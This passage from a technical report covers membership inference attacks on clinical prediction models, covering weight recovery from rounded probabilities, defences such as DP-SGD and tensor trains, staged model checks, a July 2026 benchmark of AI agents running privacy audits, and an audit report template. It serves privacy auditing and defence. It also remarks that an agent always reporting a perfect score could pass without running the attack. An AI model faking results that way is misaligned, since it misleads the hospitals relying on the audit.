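| Target model | Yes-or-no answers | Exact probabilities | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained once | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Logistic regression, averaged over many training runs | 91% | 99% | over 99.9% |
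| Small neural network | 74% | 86% | 63% |
| Averaged logistic regression, group of 35 only | 51% | 92% | 100% |

Yes-or-no answers hid the group of 35 but not the larger groups. Averaging many training runs, as the developers of LORIS did, made the attack more successful because it removes random differences between models and makes the effect of the training patients clearer.

Withholding the weights of a logistic regression achieves little if users can see exact probabilities. The logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each query gives one equation, and 22 suitable queries are enough to recover 22 weights. The LORIS website rounds its outputs, yet Pareja Monturiol and colleagues recovered approximate weights from it. Their attack then assigned a 99% membership probability to the group used to train LORIS, and 81% to a group from the same original dataset that the developers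 had used only for testing.

The attack on the neural network did worse with the weights than with the probabilities. But anyone who has the weights can calculate the probabilities, so this result does not make the weights safe to publish.

The researchers' defence rebuilds a model from its rounded answers as a chain of small matrices, called a tensor train. In the strictest version for logistic regression, the attack was right 67% of the time with yes-or-no answers and 82% with probabilities, and the prediction AUC for the largest training group fell from 0.74 to 0.68. When a logistic regression was instead trained with differential privacy at ε = 10, the attack was right 72% and 78% of the time, respectively, and the prediction AUC was 0.73. Differential privacy, which is simpler and better understood, was therefore at least as attractive.

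Scrambling a model's probabilities while keeping its answers in the same order is no more reliable. When Aerni and colleagues tested this defense, LiRA identified 2.1% of ordinary training photographs at an FPR of 0.1%. An attack that used only the model's top answer for several shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph identified almost three times as many.

Query limits help against attackers who need many answers, for example to recover the model's weights or to set a cut-off using a thousand known non-members. They cannot stop the threshold attack, which needs only one query per patient, and they have no effect once the weights are public. Tonekaboni and colleagues also warn that models of patient histories carry a risk of membership inference even when users see only the models' outputs.

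### Why federated learning does not solve the problem

Federated learning, in which hospitals share updates to a model's weights instead of records, protects against the theft or misuse of a central database.

Federated learning does not protect the finished model. If the model fitted a patient's record during training, it will give the same answer about that patient wherever the record was stored, and an attacker can compare that answer with the patient's real outcome. The updates that hospitals share during training are also a risk because they are calculated from private records, as Kehl and colleagues point out.

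Federated learning can help indirectly by making more patients available for training, which tends to reduce each patient's influence on the model. If twenty hospitals took part, a "member" label would also reveal less about where Helen was treated. To protect against attacks on the model itself, the hospitals need to add something else, such as DP-SGD.

### Checking in stages

Some researchers work with confidential records only inside trusted research environments, secure computer systems whose staff check every result before it leaves. Running LiRA on every model would take these staff a long time. Preen and Smith therefore propose three stages for models built from decision trees:

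1. Before training, rule out settings that usually produce risky models.
2. After training, examine the model's structure for signs that it singles out patients.
3. Run a full attack on the models that remain.

The first stage uses simple rules learned from the MIMIC-II patients with respiratory failure. One rule flags a decision tree that is allowed to have more than seven levels of questions, split groups of 15 or fewer patients and put seven or fewer in a leaf. On five other datasets, the rules were 89% to 97% accurate in classifying whether a combination of settings was among the riskiest fifth. Calling every combination safe would be 80% accurate, so the rules are helpful, but less so than those figures suggest.

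Avoiding the risky settings lowered predictive performance only slightly. The best prediction AUC fell by 0.0011 for decision trees on the MIMIC-III heart-failure data and by 0.005 for random forests on another dataset. For those random forests, the attack AUC fell by 0.13.

The second stage is based on the rules that statistics offices use for published tables. A model fails if it has nearly as many adjustable values as training records, if it puts very few patients in one group, or if it gives some outcome a probability close to zero. A tree with Helen alone in a leaf would fail. Nearly all the models that failed these checks were also vulnerable to the LiRA attack, but so were many that passed. A failed check is therefore a good reason to withhold a model, but a model that passes is still worth testing with the full attack.

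Forecasting transformers have no leaves, so a hospital would need other quick checks for them. The ratio of test loss to training loss is an obvious candidate, but it too could only identify models that shouldn't be released.

A hospital running the full attack has to measure the risk to the most exposed patients as well as the average. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models to measure the exposure of each photograph in a standard collection. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack recognised the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time, compared with 4% for the whole collection. Planting 500 vulnerable examples gave similar information with only 64 models, but the right examples depended on the defence. Mislabelled photographs revealed leakage under some defences but very little under others. Nobody has worked out which planted records would best imitate the most exposed patients in an hourly forecast.

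They also recommend comparing any new defence with DP-SGD at similar accuracy, even if DP-SGD's ε is then too high to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. On the photographs, DP-SGD with an ε above 3,000 leaked about a tenth as much as the best of the five other defences and was slightly more accurate. Fracarolli and colleagues did not compare ZOO-PCA with DP-SGD at similar accuracy.

### AI agents as auditors

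Few hospitals employ anyone who can carry out such attacks. In July 2026, Eniolade published a test of whether AI agents could carry them out. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and a written description of the audit, and had to write and run its own code in at most 40 steps. Three of the six tasks used models that predict death from MIMIC-IV records, and the other three used models that diagnose breast cancer.

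The agents had to calculate four scores and combine them into a total out of 100. Resistance to small changes in the input counted for 35%, resistance to membership inference for 25%, and the accuracy of the predicted probabilities for 20%. The remaining 20% depended on how far a patient's data had to change before the prediction flipped.

Three agents each attempted every task three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each succeeded in all 18 attempts, at total costs of about $12 and $8 respectively. GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded in 11 of its 18 attempts and cost $27. In five of its failures it never wrote the report, and in another it submitted an empty file. In the remaining failure it calculated all four scores correctly but added them up to 34.8 instead of 56.8. Newer agents would probably make fewer such mistakes.

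The experiment shows that agents can follow a detailed audit plan, but it doesn't show that they can find a privacy leak. None of the six models leaked much, and the correct membership scores were all between 0.965 and 1. Eniolade accepted any answer within 0.10 of the correct one, so an agent that always reported a perfect score of 1 would have passed this part without running an attack. A better test would include models that are known to leak.

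The audit plan could also miss serious leaks. Its membership score reflects only the attack's average accuracy. A model that revealed every training patient could still score 75 in total, enough to be rated "conditional" instead of "not recommended".

A hospital that uses an online agent also has to protect the records during the audit. The output of each command goes to the company that runs the agent, so a command that prints a few rows of data would send patients' records outside the hospital.

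### What an audit report should state

A reader of an audit needs to know who the attacker was supposed to be, how good the attack was and what happened to the most exposed patients. The entries below describe an invented forecasting model:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and training data | Version 2.1, trained on 24,000 stays of 20,000 sepsis patients |
| What membership reveals | The person had sepsis and received treatment at this hospital |
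| Non-members | 5,000 sepsis patients from the same years, set aside at random before training |
| Attacker's access | 48 hours of measurements and exact forecasts, but no weights |
| Attacks | Threshold attack, and LiRA with 64 reference models trained with the same defence |
| Proof that the attacks work | Attack AUC of 0.99 on a deliberately overfitted copy |
| Average result for patients | Attack AUC of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.59) |
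| Result at a strict cut-off | 120 of 20,000 members and 5 of 5,000 non-members labelled "member" |
| Most exposed patients | 14 with an attack AUC of at least 0.95 over 200 training runs, 9 of them with blood cancer |
| Average loss | 0.46 on training patients, 0.50 on test patients |
| Cost of the defence | Test loss of 0.50, compared with 0.48 without it and 0.52 with DP-SGD |
| Not tested | Attackers who have the weights |

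At the strict cut-off, the true-positive rate is six times the false-positive rate, but that ratio depends on only five non-members mislabelled as members. The row on exposed patients would justify withholding the model, even though the average result looks harmless.

Regulators and the hospital's privacy staff should see the whole report. The public version can leave out details that would identify the 14 patients, as well as the average training loss, which an attacker could use as a cut-off. The hospital should repeat the audit each time it retrains the model, because the next version may expose different people.
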